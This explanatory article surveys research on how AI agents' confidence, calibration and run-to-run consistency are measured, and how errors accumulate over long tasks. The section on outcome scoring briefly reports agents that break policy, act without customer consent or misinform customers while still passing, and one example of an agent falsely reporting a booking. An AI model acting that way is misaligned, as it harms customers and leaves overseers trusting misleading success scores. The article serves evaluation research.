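# Calibration and consistency of AI agents over long tasks, and what task success can hide

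## What do calibration, consistency and internal state mean for an agent?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in an environment through tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a booking system, and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Agents now work for hours, over hundreds of steps. Their developers mostly judge them by whether they complete the task, but a high success rate doesn't guarantee that an agent is well calibrated or consistent. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual rate of success, so that it completes about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. It is consistent if its results or behaviour stay similar from one attempt at a task to the next, or from the beginning of a single attempt to its end. Calibration and consistency both depend partly on how well the agent keeps track of its environment,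 which is harder to observe than the final result.

### The parts of an agent's task

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents. One part simulates a small airline with a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent cannot see the database directly. It has 13 tools, six of which can change the records, and a document with the airline's rules. A second language model plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent never sees. In one example, the customer wants to change a basic economy ticket. The rules forbid this, so the agent has to refuse and then propose cancelling the reservation and booking another flight.

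Each round of thought, action and observation is a *step*: the agent reasons that it needs the reservation, calls the lookup tool and reads the record that comes back. A *run* is one attempt at the task from start to finish, here from the customer's first message to the end of the conversation. The *trajectory* is the full record of the steps in that run. (The vocabulary varies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial" and a trajectory a "transcript".)

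The model's *context* is the text available to it when it produces its next output. The *harness* is the software that supplies the model with tools, memory and context. In a short conversation the context may contain the whole trajectory, but in a long one the harness often cuts or summarises earlier steps. Any test of an agent therefore tests a model and a harness together. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used a single harness for each of their two benchmarks and warn that other harnesses could give qualitatively different results.

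### What the agent cannot see

When the conversation begins, the agent does not know what kind of ticket the customer has, which other flights have seats, or which alternatives the customer would accept. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) divides the hidden state of a τ-bench task into a snapshot of the database and the customer's context, meaning their identity, preferences and progress through the dialogue. The customer may disclose this context only gradually. Decision theorists model such situations as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent's actions change the environment's true state, but the agent receives only observations that depend on that state.

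The *belief state* is the set of probabilities that the agent should give to the possible states of its environment, given all it has seen:

b_t(s) = P(s_t = s | h_t)

Here s_t is the true state at step t, h_t is the history of actions and observations up to that step, and b_t(s) is the probability that the true state is s.

An agent that keeps a whole distribution over states, rather than only the most likely one, can judge when to gather more information before acting. Suppose that 30% of the airline's tickets are basic economy, which can't be changed, and that the agent has not yet opened the reservation. The most likely state is that the customer can change the ticket. If the agent considered only that state, it would promise the change and be wrong 30% of the time. If it also considered the 30% chance of being wrong, it would have a reason to look up the reservation first. Kaelbling,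 Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, make the same argument about a lost robot, which may do better to read a map or ask for directions than to act on its best guess.

After an action a and an observation o, the new belief in each state s′ follows from Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ P(o | a, b)

T is the probability that the action leads from state s to state s′, and O is the probability of the observation once the environment is in s′. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with a corridor of four cells, in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The robot starts out equally likely to be in any of those three. It tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the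 goal. Its belief is now 10% for the first cell, 45% for the second and 45% for the fourth. It tries to move east again and gets the same observation. If it had been in the second cell, this move would probably have taken it to the goal, so its belief shifts to 10%, 16% and 74%.

A properly computed belief state contains everything in the history that bears on the present state. But in practice, an agent can have the complete history in its context and still lack a coherent picture of the present. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Memory* that a long context mixes evidence about past states with the agent's earlier conclusions, some of which no longer hold. For example, if the agent cancels a reservation at step 9, the record it read at step 3 still shows the reservation as active. Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agent-BRACE* that a free-text summary tends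 to keep one best guess and drop the uncertainty, so "probably a standard ticket" becomes "a standard ticket".

### Three things called internal state

The phrase "internal state" can refer to an agent's beliefs about its environment, its confidence that it will succeed, or the model's activations. Researchers measure these in different ways.

*Beliefs about the environment* concern facts such as the type of ticket. Researchers usually measure them in games or simulations, where they know the true state. They can ask the model what it believes or require it to write its beliefs down as it works. Singh and colleagues trained small Qwen models to maintain a list of separate claims about a text-based game world, each labeled on a scale from "confirmed" to "unknown". They compared the labels with the facts and found that the mean squared error fell from 0.40 to 0.28 during a game as evidence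 came in.

*Confidence in success* is the probability that the run as a whole will achieve its goal. An agent can be certain about the ticket and still doubt that it will find a flight the customer wants. The simplest way to measure this confidence is to ask the agent, as Rabanser and colleagues do at the end of each run. Another is to use the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens (words or parts of words) it produced. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, argue that the last step alone is a poor guide, because one early mistake can lead to high confidence in a completely wrong result. For example, if the agent opens the wrong reservation at step 2, every later step may still go smoothly. They therefore compute 48 features from the token probabilities of all the steps and fit a simple statistical model that uses these features to predict success.

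*Activations* are the numbers inside a model as it processes text. They have no plain meaning on their own, so researchers interpret them by training a *probe*, usually a simple linear model, to predict a quantity they already know from the activations. Predicting a fact about the environment can give an estimate of the agent's belief, while predicting whether the run succeeds can give an estimate of its confidence. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, trained probes to predict from a coding agent's activations whether its run would succeed. Providers of closed models do not provide access to activations, so most of this work uses open-weight models that are much less capable than the current frontier models.

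The measurements often disagree. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play games with hidden information, and compared what the models said about the hidden facts with what probes could decode from their activations. The decoded beliefs were more accurate in four out of five comparisons. The models made poor use of both kinds of belief when choosing actions. In about 95% of repeated two-player matrix games, the best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play. A probe might work out the answer itself from information copied into the activations. To check for this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of linear model on the raw facts in the prompt. It came close to the probe at estimating how often an opponent chose each action, which is little more than counting,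 but stayed near chance on quantities that require real inference.

Stated confidence may also measure something other than the chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) removed the part of models' stated confidence that is shared with token probabilities. The remainder still correlated with whether the model would later commit to its answer or abstain, but had almost no relation to correctness. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes gave better confidence estimates than the models' own statements in all three domains it tested. Both results come from question answering, which has no long trajectory in which a mistake can build up.

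### How to score confidence

The same three scores apply to any confidence number, whatever its source. Each score uses a list of runs, each with a confidence c between 0 and 1 and an outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and the actual rate of success. The evaluator sorts the N runs into bins of similar confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages the differences in proportion to the number of runs n_b in each:

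ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |success rate in b − average confidence in b|

*Discrimination* is the ability of the confidence scores to separate successes from failures. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. Ties count as half, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains, so confidence that carries no information scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

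The *Brier score* is the mean of (c − y)² over all runs. It is a proper scoring rule, so an agent gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes.

Suppose two agents each attempt the same ten tasks and succeed at the same seven. Agent A reports 70% confidence on every task. Agent B reports 90% on the tasks where it succeeds and 50% on those where it fails.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
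|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the seven successes | 70% | 90% |
| Confidence on the three failures | 70% | 50% |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.22 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.082 |

Agent A has a single bin, where confidence and success rate are both 70%, so its ECE is 0. All 21 pairs of a success and a failure are tied in confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21. Agent B has two bins. It always succeeds when its confidence is 90%, a gap of 0.1, and always fails when its confidence is 50%, a gap of 0.5, so its ECE is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22. Every success has higher confidence than every failure, so its AUROC is 1. Its Brier score is (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.5²) / 10 = 0.082.

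Agent B is worse calibrated than Agent A but clearly more useful to anyone who has to find the failures. A supervisor who checks every run with confidence below 80% would check three of Agent B's runs and catch all three mistakes. Under the same rule, the supervisor would have to check all ten of Agent A's runs, and with any cut-off below 70% would check none of them.

The Brier score favours Agent B because it reflects both calibration and discrimination, and *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) notes that it can be split into a part for each. Agent A's 0.21 is entirely a failure to discriminate, while Agent B's 0.082 is entirely miscalibration. Miscalibration is much easier to repair. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so an evaluator can stretch or shift them without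 losing discrimination. If a supervisor learned to read Agent B's 90% as near-certain success and its 50% as near-certain failure, most of its calibration error would vanish, although ten tasks are far too few to justify such a reading. Rescaling can't help Agent A, because it gives every task the same confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that networks of its time had become worse calibrated even as they became more accurate, and recommended a form of rescaling called temperature scaling.

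An agent can also easily get a perfect ECE like Agent A's without any insight into the tasks. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives an example in which a forecaster who always predicts 50% has an ECE that shrinks towards zero as forecasts accumulate, while one who reports the true probability of each event has an ECE of at least one third. Mammen and colleagues found something similar when they tested DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a small coding model, on command-line tasks, of which it completed 22.5%. A confidence score based on its token probabilities had an excellent ECE of 0.006, but its AUROC was 0.482, which is no better than chance. Its Brier score was 0.175, slightly worse than the 0.174 that a constant answer of 22.5% would have earned. A score based on how the model's activations changed from step to step separated successes from failures much better, with an AUROC of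 0.727, but its ECE was much larger, at 0.093, so an evaluator who looked only at ECE would have picked the first score.

Published figures also follow different conventions. Rabanser and colleagues report 1 − ECE and 1 − Brier, so that higher is always better. Their printed formula for AUROC counts ties as 0, so applied literally it would give Agent A a discrimination score of 0 instead of 0.5.

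### Consistency, and why it is not correctness

Consistency *between runs* is how similar an agent's outcomes and behaviour are across separate attempts at the same task. An agent given the same flight-change request ten times may make the right booking every time or only seven times. Researchers measure outcome and behaviour separately because runs with the same outcome can still differ in their steps. For example, one run may check the fare rules before searching for flights, and another may check them afterwards.

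Consistency *within a run* means that the steps of one trajectory fit together. An agent that reads at step 3 that the ticket is basic economy, and at step 12 quotes the customer a fee for changing it, has contradicted itself, and a single run is enough to show this. But a change of mind is not always a contradiction. If the customer mentions at step 8 that a different airport would also work, the agent should revise its plan. Its belief state should change exactly as much as the new observation warrants. Sobotka and colleagues measure this by correlating the changes in a model's beliefs with the changes that Bayes' rule prescribes.

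An agent can have either kind of consistency without the other. One that makes the same contradictory offer at step 12 of every run is consistent between runs but not within them. It is also wrong every time, and such repeated errors are common enough to matter. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared repeated runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Overall, consistent behaviour was associated with correct answers, but much of that association came from easy tasks, on which agents tend to be both consistent and right. On hard tasks, models behaved consistently in 61 cases, and their answers were marked wrong in 52 of them. The paper attributes about 70% of these to a genuine commitment to a wrong answer.

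Similar activations across runs don't reliably indicate that an answer is correct either. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) compared Llama's activations across repeated runs on questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires the model to combine several facts. The levels of similarity for questions the model answered consistently and correctly overlapped with those for questions it answered consistently but wrongly.

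### What outcome scoring leaves out

Most benchmarks use *outcome scoring*, which is based only on a run's final result. In τ-bench, a run scores 1 if the database ends in the single correct state and the agent's messages contain the required information, and 0 otherwise. The method is fast and objective, and it catches some false reports, such as Anthropic's example of an agent that tells the customer the flight is booked when the database contains no reservation.

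A success score does not measure how the agent reached the result. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for a good run, since an agent can process a return without the customer's explicit consent, against policy, and still leave the database in the right state. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) applied procedural checks to τ-bench runs and classed 27–78% of the successes as corrupt because the agent had broken a rule or misinformed the customer along the way. An agent can also succeed by finding the answer instead of working it out. In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) placed either the correct answer or a matched wrong one where an agent could find it. In one set of tests, agents scored 19 to 26 percentage points higher when the correct answer was available than when the wrong one was.

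Errors in outcome scoring carry over into the confidence scores, because y in every formula above is the outcome score. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, after earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Measured calibration improved on the cleaner set. This is to be expected, because an agent that solves a task and is rightly sure of it looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

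Agents A and B would both score seven out of ten even with a perfect answer key. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to record the agent's confidence in each run. Measuring consistency between runs requires several attempts at the same task, and most benchmarks report only one. To measure consistency within a run and the accuracy of the agent's beliefs, the evaluator has to compare what the agent took to be true at each step of the trajectory with what was true in the environment at that moment.

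## Does the same agent do the same thing twice?

An agent that completes a task once may fail the next time. A language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so two runs of the same task can take different steps and end differently. To find out how often this happens, researchers repeat each task several times and count the successes.

### Three ways to count successes

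*pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If each run of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate several solutions, test them and keep one that works. An airline needs pass^k, because each customer gets only one run and all of them expect the right booking.

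Rabanser and colleagues use a third measure, *outcome consistency*, which averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time.

Suppose an agent succeeds in four runs out of five. Its observed success rate is 0.8, so its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. If 0.8 is also its true probability of success, its chance of succeeding at least once in five runs (pass@5) is 1 − 0.2⁵, or almost 1, while its chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5) is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

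| Success rate per run | pass@5 | pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| 5% | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has the same outcome consistency score, 0.36, as one that fails 80% of the time. The score can look low even when runs usually agree. The chance that two runs end differently is half the difference between the score and 1, so at 0.36 two runs still end the same way 68% of the time.

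Over a whole benchmark, these measures distinguish agents with the same average success rate. One agent might always solve the same 60% of tasks, while another has a 60% chance on every task. The first would have a pass^8 of 60%, and the second less than 2%. GPT-4o fell between them on τ-bench. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* recounts that its score dropped from 60% for one run to 25% for eight.

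Small numbers of runs also distort the estimates. The unbiased estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs are all successes, so pass^2 is 0.60, whereas squaring the observed success rate gives 0.64. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the exact sampling variance of such estimates and separates variation between runs from differences between tasks. Outcome consistency is also biased upward. If the true success rate is 50%, five runs give an average score of 0.20 instead of 0.

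The formula in the preprint by Rabanser and colleagues scored a task 0 unless all five runs had the same outcome, according to the team's public dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The final paper corrects this, so its figures are not comparable with the preprint's.

### How much agents vary

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the newest. Each model attempted every task five times. Besides the 26 τ-bench tasks, the team used 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, running code and reading files.

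On the dashboard, the four most accurate agents succeed 75–80% of the time and score 0.81 to 0.87 on outcome consistency. At those scores, two runs of the same task end differently about 7–10% of the time, or 8–12% after correcting for the upward bias in scores based on only five runs. Ten of the other agents score between 0.55 and 0.73. The least accurate agent succeeds only 17% of the time but scores 0.80, almost as high as the top four, because it fails most tasks on every run.

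The team also compared the agents' actions between runs. *Distributional* trajectory consistency measures how similar the mix of actions is, and *sequential* trajectory consistency measures how similar their order is. Suppose one run checks the fare rules, searches for flights and books, while another searches, checks the rules and books. The mix is identical and scores 1, but turning one sequence into the other means changing two of the three actions, so the order scores only 0.33. The 15 agents scored 0.77–0.90 for the mix and 0.58–0.78 for the order. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents reliably choose similar actions but vary in when they take them, and see this as a weakness in planning. Part of the gap is built into the measures, however, because two runs with the same order must have the same mix, while runs with the same mix can differ in order.

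The resources an agent uses, such as time, money and tool calls, also vary between runs. Scores for resource consistency ranged from 0.68 to 0.81. A score of 0.74 means that the standard deviation is about 30% of the mean.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a more capable model has more ways to solve a task, so its runs can vary more. Over time, their overall reliability score, which combines consistency with calibrated confidence and robustness to disturbances, rose much less than accuracy. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA and only slightly more reliable on τ-bench.

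Newer results from other kinds of task are more favourable to strong models. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) had two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, diagnose each software failure three times. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2–7 percentage points higher for Sol. But the share solved in some attempts and not in others was 32–36% for Luna and 7–8% for Sol, so Sol's advantage was mostly reliability.

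Runs of the same model still sometimes disagree when they receive exactly the same data. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed simulated samples and decided whether they contained a predictable pattern. Two runs on the same sample reached opposite conclusions 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. The older and smaller Qwen3-32B was far less consistent. When a weak pattern was present, its three runs all agreed on only 15% of samples.

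A stable average can hide much of this variation, because a task that flips from success to failure often cancels out one that flips the other way. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, found that GPT-5.4's success rate had a standard deviation of only 1.21 percentage points over three complete reruns. *AgentLens* (2026) also found a stable average for the coding model GLM-5.1, whose quality score averaged 67.28 over five runs with a standard deviation of 0.94. Yet of the 32 test cases, the model passed 15 in every run, failed one in every run, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others.

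When models have similar scores, even the averages can mislead. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* repeatedly drew one run per question for each of its four models, and 29% of the resulting rankings differed from the ranking based on all the runs.

### How runs can differ at temperature zero

*Temperature* controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable one, so identical inputs should give identical outputs. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could and still found variation.

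This happens because computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how the processor schedules its work and on how many other users' requests the server handles in the same batch. These tiny differences can change which of two tokens ranks higher when their probabilities are nearly equal. One different token may change a search query, which then returns different results, and from then on the two runs work from different information. On the open web, the pages themselves can also change between runs.

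How much an agent's behavior varies between identical runs depends on the model and the task. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* ran each of 20 questions five times at temperature zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took the same sequence of actions every time, while GPT-5 averaged 1.4 different sequences per question and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3. At a temperature of 0.7, the averages ranged from 1.6 to 3.3, but accuracy hardly changed. In *MemCode* (2026), a test of memory over long conversations, six runs of GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero differed by at most 13 correct answers out of 1,540.

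The temperature setting complicates the comparison between old and new models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't let users set the temperature, so Rabanser and colleagues left them on their default settings. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore ran with whatever randomness their providers had chosen, while GPT-4 Turbo ran with almost none. Some of the slow progress in consistency may come from this difference. For the other models, Rabanser and colleagues warn that temperature zero may overstate the reliability users would get, since the most accurate setting is sometimes higher. They also acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that their choice of measures is partly subjective.

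### Does consistency mean that the agent is right?

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* found that agents were more accurate on questions where their actions varied less between runs. Four models each answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times, for 8,000 runs in total, using one tool to search for documents, one to read them and one to submit an answer. A model was right 82–87% of the time on questions where it used at most two different sequences of actions, but only 41–65% of the time where it used four or more.

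Easy questions account for much of this gap, so the study also sorted the questions by how often the four models got them right. On the 132 easy questions, consistent behaviour still went with higher accuracy for Gemini (by 17 points), Llama (11) and GPT-5 (7), but not for Claude, which was right more than 90% of the time whether or not it behaved consistently. On the 32 medium questions, the advantage ranged from 6 to 34 points, though some of the groups were very small.

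On the 36 hard questions, consistent behaviour went with lower accuracy for three of the four models. These questions produced the 61 consistent cases mentioned earlier, each pairing one model with one question, of which 52 were marked wrong. About 30% of the 52 were scoring mistakes, such as marking "Pasek and Paul" wrong because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul". With more lenient scoring, consistent behaviour again went with higher accuracy for all four models, by 9 to 16 points. But about 36 of the 61 cases were still real errors, so on hard questions a consistent agent was more often wrong than right.

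Part of this result follows from the definition of "hard", which covers questions that the models mostly got wrong. The result therefore shows that consistency is weak evidence of correctness when a question may be too difficult for the model, not that consistency causes errors. Users usually don't know in advance which questions are too difficult.

Consistent errors also limit what an operator can gain by running an agent several times. Taking the majority answer from three runs improved accuracy by at most 2 points, since a vote can't correct a mistake that every run makes. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed worked better for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama. It raised their accuracy to 87–88% but left 38–46% of the questions unanswered. Gemini gained only about one point. Claude was both the most accurate and the most consistent model, yet 61% of its errors were consistent ones,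 compared with 25% of Llama's. The errors that remain in a better agent may therefore be harder to detect by running it again.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found a similar association in office tasks such as scheduling meetings and sending emails. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, attempted 19 tasks ten times each at a temperature of 1.0. On tasks where a model called nearly the same sequence of tools each time, it succeeded in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% where the sequence varied more. Variation in tool inputs, such as "Alice" or "alice", was not significantly related to success.

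Yagubyan argues that this rules out the explanation that agents are merely consistently wrong, but the evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. Almost 10% of the runs in the more consistent group still failed, and the comparison does not control for difficulty. Vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" produced more varied sequences than clear ones. Part of the result also follows from the scoring. A run counted as correct only if it called all the required tools, so an agent that omits one in some runs is by definition both less consistent and less often correct.

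### Comparing actions in the same situation

Comparing trajectories step by step has a further flaw. If one run takes an extra step at the beginning, every later action shifts by one place, and two runs that do the same thing can look different. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, avoid this by comparing what an agent does each time it is in the same situation, whichever step that happens to be. They merge the runs into a graph in which each node is a situation and each arrow is an action. The consistency at a node is the share of pairs of runs that took the same action there:

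S_v = agreeing pairs at v ÷ all pairs at v

A situation that only one run reached scores 0. To score the whole task, the method multiplies each situation's S_v by the number of runs that reached it, adds the results, and divides by the total number of actions in all the runs.

In one household simulation, the agent had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. Of ten runs, five began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop. That means 20 of the 45 possible pairs of runs started the same way, so consistency at the start was 0.44. All ten later reached a second countertop, took identical actions from there and succeeded.

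Ma and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4-mini on three benchmarks, with ten runs per task. Their consistency score predicted whether an agent would succeed in at least half of its runs with an average AUROC of 0.811, compared with 0.729 for the best earlier consistency measure. It worked best in the household simulation (0.91–0.96) and worst on WebShop, a simulated online shop (0.64–0.72). In nearly all WebShop runs, the agent searches, opens a product, chooses options and buys, so it can repeat the same steps and buy the wrong item each time. On some WebShop tasks, the agents were highly consistent and never succeeded.

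The high scores in the household simulation may be partly due to the length of the runs. Failed tasks there averaged 46–48 steps, close to the limit of 50, while successful ones averaged 15–23. A long, wandering run passes through many situations that no other run reaches, and each of these lowers the score. Ma and colleagues did not compare their measure with a simple count of steps, so it is unclear how much the graph adds. The score also applies to a task as a whole, so it can show that an agent is unreliable on a task but can't identify which of the ten runs went wrong.

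An agent may also repeat its approach to one task without having a stable approach across tasks. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) examined 9,191 attempts by six older models to fix software bugs. They trained a model to predict success from 12 features of each trajectory, such as its length and the share of steps that edited files. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to each prediction and measured how similar these contributions were between runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's similarity score was about 0.8 both within and across tasks. Llama 405B's was 0.35 for repeated attempts at the same task but only 0.07 across different tasks.

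GPT-4o and Llama 405B fixed about the same share of bugs (25% and 26%), but GPT-4o had a cross-task score of 0.81. This suggests that a uniform approach doesn't necessarily bring more success. However, the gap between the models' scores is hard to interpret, because only 116 of the runs used GPT-4o and all the Llama agents shared one harness, which may explain some of the gap. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the 12 features directly, without the prediction model, all six models scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the gap between the Llama agents and the others disappeared.

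### When variation is harmless

Different routes need not be a problem. In the saltshaker runs, looking around first added a step and changed nothing else. Variation can also help. On the hard HotpotQA questions, models that varied their approach found the right answer at least once in 27 of 69 cases. Rabanser and colleagues accept that exploring several routes may help an agent cope with unexpected obstacles, and that a brainstorming tool should give different ideas each time. They advise leaving trajectory consistency out of the overall score where this flexibility is useful.

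The order of actions matters more when they are hard to undo. An agent can search for flights and read the fare rules in either order, but if it cancels the old ticket before checking whether the new flight has seats, it may leave the customer with no flight. It could still pass a test in which seats happen to be available. An agent that varies its sequence of actions is also harder to audit, because a reviewer who has approved one sequence has not approved the others.

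Variation in outcomes is harder to excuse. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that, given the same request and policy, approves a refund in three runs and refuses it in two. Whichever answer is correct, some customers will get the wrong one, and two people with identical claims may be treated differently.

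## Do agents lose track as a task gets longer?

Even an agent that rarely makes mistakes will probably make one if the task is long enough. How soon it loses track depends partly on whether it can repair its mistakes and whether one mistake makes the next more likely.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never repairs an error. Its chance of completing t steps without a mistake is then p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to s:

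H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

An agent has to halve its error rate per step to double the length of task it can complete. Going from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step doubles the length once, and going from 99.5% to 99.75% doubles it again. Progress can therefore seem to be slowing on a test of single steps while the length of task that agents can complete keeps growing exponentially. But agents can complete only much shorter tasks when high reliability is required. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right can take only about ten steps before its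 chance of making no errors drops below 99%.

Neither assumption holds for real agents. Agents can repair many errors. A coding agent that introduces a bug may see a test fail and fix it, so it can last much longer than the formula predicts. Errors are also not independent, since misreading the user's request at the start can spoil every later step.

Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the non-profit evaluator METR publishes its measurements, reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every step carried the same risk, it would have had about the same chance of success on all of them.

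### A long task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy per step stays constant when all the steps are equally hard. Their task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each step it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

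The team first tested open-weight Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. But by the 15th step, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with constant accuracy would do that badly only if it got each step right no more than about 95.5% of the time.

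Accuracy per step fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong, so the decline was not simply due to earlier errors carrying forward.

They also tested the parts of the task separately. The models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. When they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, their accuracy slowly declined, and it declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The difficulty therefore came from keeping track of the total while doing something else. Larger models lasted many more steps than smaller ones, although nearly all the models could do a single step.

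### How errors lead to more errors

The decline might occur because the growing context makes the task harder, or because the model's earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at step 100.

Both explanations were partly right. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at step 100 than at the start. Much larger models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect under the same conditions. But all of these models, including the larger ones, became less accurate the more errors the history contained.

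Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest it happens because language models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a transcript full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total. They compare it to earlier findings that a model's personality can shift during a long conversation, though here the shift is towards a personality that makes mistakes.

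The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models trained to reason did so before each answer. Their accuracy at step 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had rewarded these models for correct answers instead of likely continuations. Another is that the reasoning from earlier steps was no longer in the context, so the models worked through each step afresh. In the reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

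Other remedies worked less well. Models that wrote out their reasoning only because of the prompt still got worse as the errors in their history increased. Telling models to check their previous total first had mixed results, because the checks used up context and sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors. Hiding older steps helped, but only because this task never requires a model to remember anything older than the current total.

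Reasoning also let models do far more in one go. Sinha and colleagues gave models lists of words all at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six words. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps, and Claude's to about one in 2,000. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

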